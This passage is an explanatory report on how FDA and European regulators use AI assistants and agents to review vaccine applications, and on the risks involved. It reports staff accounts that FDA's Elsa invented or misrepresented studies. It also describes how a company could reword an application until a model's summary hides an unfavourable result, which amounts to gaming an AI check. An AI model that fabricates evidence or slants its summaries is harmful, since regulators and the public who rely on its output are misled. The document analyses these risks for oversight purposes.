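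FDA's draft guidance is also unclear about such a case. It excludes models used only to write submissions, unless they affect product quality or the reliability of study results. FDA advises companies to ask early if they are unsure whether the guidance applies.

A manufacturer that sells in both the US and the EU may also face conflicting expectations. FDA's draft leaves room for a model that adapts during use, but the current draft of Annex 22 would rule it out for critical work. Factories that export to the EU must meet EU manufacturing standards wherever they are, so a company that wanted one system for both markets would probably have to freeze the model.

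The proposed European Biotech Act would require EMA to write AI guidance for every stage from laboratory research to monitoring after approval, but in June 2026 the European Parliament and member states were still negotiating the Act. Regulators have warned that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. For uses that could change a licence or release a vaccine lot, companies will probably need to agree on the evidence with regulators case by case, as the developer of the liver-biopsy tool AIM-NASH did.

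## What changes when the regulator also uses AI?

While regulators decide what to require of companies' models, their own staff have begun using language models to read companies' submissions. FDA's main tool is Elsa, an assistant for reading, writing and summarising. European regulators have several tools, many of them for searching documents. People still make the decisions, but a tool can influence a decision by changing which evidence they see.

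### FDA's assistant and its agents

FDA launched its AI tool Elsa in June 2025 for all employees, from scientific reviewers to inspectors. Buntz (2025), in *HHS turns on ChatGPT across the department, citing admin burden*, reports that reviewers used Elsa to summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, had said Elsa would revolutionise drug approval, but according to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, he later told CNN that most staff used it for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarising meetings.

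In July 2025, CNN reported that Elsa, the FDA's generative AI, made things up. Three employees said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One of CNN's sources said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Elsa also had no access to many of the documents reviewers needed to judge a product's safety and effectiveness (NBC Palm Springs, 2025). Some employees found it helpful for meeting notes and summaries, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*.

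Makary replied that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that staff didn't have to use Elsa. A health department spokesperson told Engadget that CNN had taken FDA's information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. But FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, conceded that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate", according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*. Judging by the title of RAPS's *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate, unlikely to ever*, the agency had earlier claimed that it couldn't.

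The staff accounts are good evidence that Elsa made these errors, but they don't show how often. FDA has since moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, so the current version may make more or fewer of them.

In December 2025, FDA also gave staff AI agents for more complex work. The tasks include reviewing products before approval, validating reviews and monitoring products on the market, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA says agentic AI is used for premarket reviews*. Using the agents is optional. To encourage staff to try them, FDA ran a two-month contest to build new ones (BioSpace's *FDA Rolls Out Agentic Models in Bid to ‘Modernize’ Regulatory Workflows*).

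Elsa 4.0, which came out in May 2026, can draft documents, analyse numerical data and run agents that staff design. FDA also combined more than 40 data sources into a platform called HALO and began connecting it to Elsa. Previously, staff had to upload each document, so they knew which documents Elsa had used. Once Elsa can search FDA's files directly, it should miss fewer relevant documents, but a reviewer may not know which documents it left out of an answer.

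The connection also makes it harder to keep companies' confidential data separate. FDA isn't allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a law firm's account of a conference in May 2026. A reviewer could break this rule by asking Elsa whether the example vaccine's antibody levels are unusually low, if the answer draws on a competitor's unpublished trial. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports an FDA official's statement that HALO separates data by centre. But a single FDA centre handles vaccines, so this alone wouldn't separate two vaccine makers' files. FDA officials also said that they can trace which sources an answer came from, and that FDA doesn't train its models on companies' data.

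Several of the people who introduced these tools have left, including Makary and Walsh. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, quotes Tala Fakhouri, formerly an AI policy official at FDA, who said it was unclear who now governed AI across the agency. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. By November 2026, FDA had set up one council for external policy and another for internal operations, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is simply what US agencies must now call AI, under an executive order that FDA (2026) explains on its website.)

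### What European regulators use

EMA and the national agencies share some of their tools. Scientific Explorer, available since March 2024, searches records of EMA's past scientific advice to companies. Since 2025 it has also included information on applications for new human medicines. An assessor of the example vaccine could use it to find what EMA told earlier applicants about counting mild cases.

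The Swedish Medical Products Agency provides a web-based toolbox, AI@MPA, to regulators across the EU. Its tools help assessors navigate product information and find relevant guidelines and past assessment reports. In 2025 the agency added REGULUS, a generative tool that processes documents and answers regulatory questions. Another new tool compares packaging, which could help an assessor notice that two vaccines come in confusingly similar boxes.

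EMA also reports that national agencies identified 61 use cases for AI in workshops in 2025. These are tasks that staff would like help with, not working tools. They fall into four areas: drafting and summarising, validation and quality assurance, finding information, and a mixed group. For the first two, the regulators plan a shared collection of tested prompts, so that assessors in different countries can give a model the same instructions.

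### One vaccine application, step by step

FDA describes only in general terms what its tools do, so the table shows where such tools could help with the example vaccine, not where regulators have used them on a real one.

| Step | What a tool could do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the application | Search earlier advice | The regulator's experts |
| First reading | Search the application and summarise it | The reviewers, who choose what to examine closely |
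| Factory inspection | Search past records for signs of risk | The inspectors |
| Clinical data | Recalculate results and draw charts | The statistical and medical reviewers |
| Review report | Draft text and compare it with the application | The reviewers, who are responsible for its conclusions |
| Advisory committee, if FDA calls one | Draft background papers | The members, whose vote isn't binding |
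| Licence | Draft the letter | An FDA official; in the EU, the European Commission, on the advice of EMA's committee |
| Lot release | Compare the manufacturer's protocol with the specifications | An official with signing authority |

FDA says human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, its analysis and how staff use its output. A signature on the review report shows who is responsible for it, but not whether that person read the original tables or only a summary.

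### What a reviewer could miss

An accurate summary can leave out the most important table. Suppose the example trial included 2,000 volunteers over 65, half of them vaccinated. If 20 of the controls and 14 of the vaccinated people fell ill, efficacy in this age group would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from −38% to 64%. Among younger volunteers, with 180 cases in the control group and 26 in the vaccinated group, it would be 86%. A summary that gave only the overall efficacy of 80% would be accurate, but the reviewer wouldn't learn that the vaccine may hardly protect older people.

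A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up, but she has nothing to look up when a summary leaves something out. Omissions were also far more common than inventions in the test of clinical summaries described earlier. She can guard against omissions by listing the tables she needs, including efficacy by age, and reading them before she asks for a summary.

Summaries can also give weak evidence too much weight. Steven Musser, an FDA food official, told the conference that AI doesn't judge the quality of studies, according to Skadden. It might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering which were better designed. For a vaccine, a model might report that ten studies found lasting protection and one did not, even if only that one followed people for more than a year.

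Another danger arises when a company and a regulator use similar models. Companies have told European regulators that they use generative AI to draft submissions or are exploring doing so. Jon Walsh, founder of the AI company Unlearn, told Drug Discovery and Development that he expects to see generative AI "on both sides for writing and review". The law firm Skadden advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing them.

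That advice is sensible for a company, but it makes a similar check by the regulator less useful. Suppose an application contains 20 mistakes. The company's model can't recognise ten of them, but it finds nine of the other ten. The company corrects those nine and files the application with 11 mistakes. If FDA's model can't recognise the same ten, it can find at most one of the 11, and the reviewer may conclude that the application is nearly free of errors. A model that caught 90% of mistakes of every kind would find about ten. Using another developer's model may not be enough, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

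A company could also reword its application until a model's summary of it sounded favourable. It might try 50 versions of the section on older volunteers and keep one whose summary didn't mention the 30%. The table would still be there, so the company would have hidden nothing from a reviewer who read the whole application.

Reviewers may also stop opening the underlying records. Suppose a programming error gave 24 of the example trial's 240 cases the wrong start date. A reviewer who compared 20 randomly chosen case records with the symptom diaries would have an 89% chance of picking at least one of the 24. If she read only a summary of the results tables, she would have almost no chance of noticing, because the tables contain totals based on the wrong dates.

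Staff shortages make it more likely that AI summaries won't be fully checked. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). At two minutes per statement, checking a summary with 600 statements would take 20 hours. A manager who introduced the tool to save time may not want to allow that much time.

### What AI could let reviewers check

The same tools could also give reviewers more time with the data. According to Skadden, FDA officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, past decisions and submissions. If better searches halved that time, a reviewer working 40 hours a week would gain ten hours. She could use those hours to read case records, or her managers could give her more applications.

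Recalculating an applicant's results is probably the regulator's most valuable use of AI. Suppose an application has 300 results tables, three of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to recalculate 30. She has a 27% chance of picking at least one of the wrong tables. A program could recalculate all 300 from the submitted data and list those that don't match. Someone has to check the program's findings, but it is quick to confirm that a table reports 40 cases and the dataset contains 46. However, the program can't detect a case that was never entered in the dataset.

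Shared prompts could make reviews more consistent too. Some assessors might forget to ask about missing swabs, whereas a standard prompt would include the question every time. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, as Skadden points out, so regulators would still need ordinary programs for calculations. If the standard prompt left out a question, every agency that relied on it could miss the same problem.

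### How much time do the tools save?

The FDA's published figures come from its own officials, and reports of those figures don't explain how the agency measured the savings. According to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*, Walsh said the share of staff who regularly use generative AI rose from about 1% in early 2025 to more than 80% by April 2026. That increase doesn't show whether their reviews are better or faster.

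| FDA's claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| In early pilots, AI cut administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes (The Decoder) | Which tasks, and whether the 20 minutes include checking the output |
| Staff process public requests for records "85% more efficiently" (Eglovitch) | Whether each request takes 85% less time, or staff handle 85% more requests per hour, which would mean 46% less time |
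| AI-assisted removal of confidential details is 98% accurate (Skadden) | Whether the 2% are secrets that the tool missed or harmless text that it removed |
| Safety studies that took three to four weeks could be available in real time (RAPS) | Whether this has happened; Walsh described it as a possibility |

None of these figures measures how accurately Elsa summarises a vaccine application. FDA has an automated system, REN Bench, for checking language models' output against its own datasets. If the agency published the results for each task, outsiders could judge whether Elsa was good enough for that task. The most useful figure for a vaccine review would be how often a summary omits a result that an experienced reviewer considers important.

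The European Medicines Agency acknowledges that research on AI tools for regulatory assessment still has gaps, including how to validate and audit them. So far, European regulators have told the public more about what their tools are for than about how well they work.

### What can outsiders learn about AI's part in a decision?

The public can find out in general terms what FDA uses AI for, but can learn little from this about any one decision. The agency's list of AI uses grew by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study cited by Bilodeau. In November 2026, FDA said its staff could use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations. A parent could not tell from the list or the statement whether a reviewer had relied on an AI summary of a childhood vaccine's side effects.

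Even companies may have to guess whether the FDA used AI in preparing a letter they receive. FDA officials had said publicly that the agency didn't use AI for enforcement or external communications, but officials at the May conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about advertising. Skadden therefore advises companies to look for signs of unreviewed AI analysis in the letters they receive.

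An advisory committee is in a better position because its members can question FDA's staff. Before a meeting on Moderna's flu vaccine in June 2026, FDA scientists published their concerns about shortcomings in the company's data (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*). Committee members can challenge concerns they read about, but may not know about a table that a summary left out. They could ask which parts of the application FDA's staff read in full, which results they recalculated, and whether a model chose or drafted anything in the background papers. FDA is now seeking new committee members, according to Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026), and could recruit some who know how these tools fail.

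Members of the public can request records, but FDA receives about 12,000 requests a year and might not answer until long after the decision. FDA could more simply attach a short statement to each review, giving the tool and its version, what staff used it for, who checked the output and what errors they found. FDA's draft guidance already recommends that companies describe their own models in much more detail. Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026) describes an FDA plan for greater transparency that includes wider access to inspection records. FDA could add these statements to that plan.

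FDA could reasonably withhold some details of its AI use, because a company that knew the exact model and prompts could tailor its application to them, as in the example of the 50 rewritten versions. FDA could withhold the prompts and still disclose which tasks it gave to AI and who checked the results.
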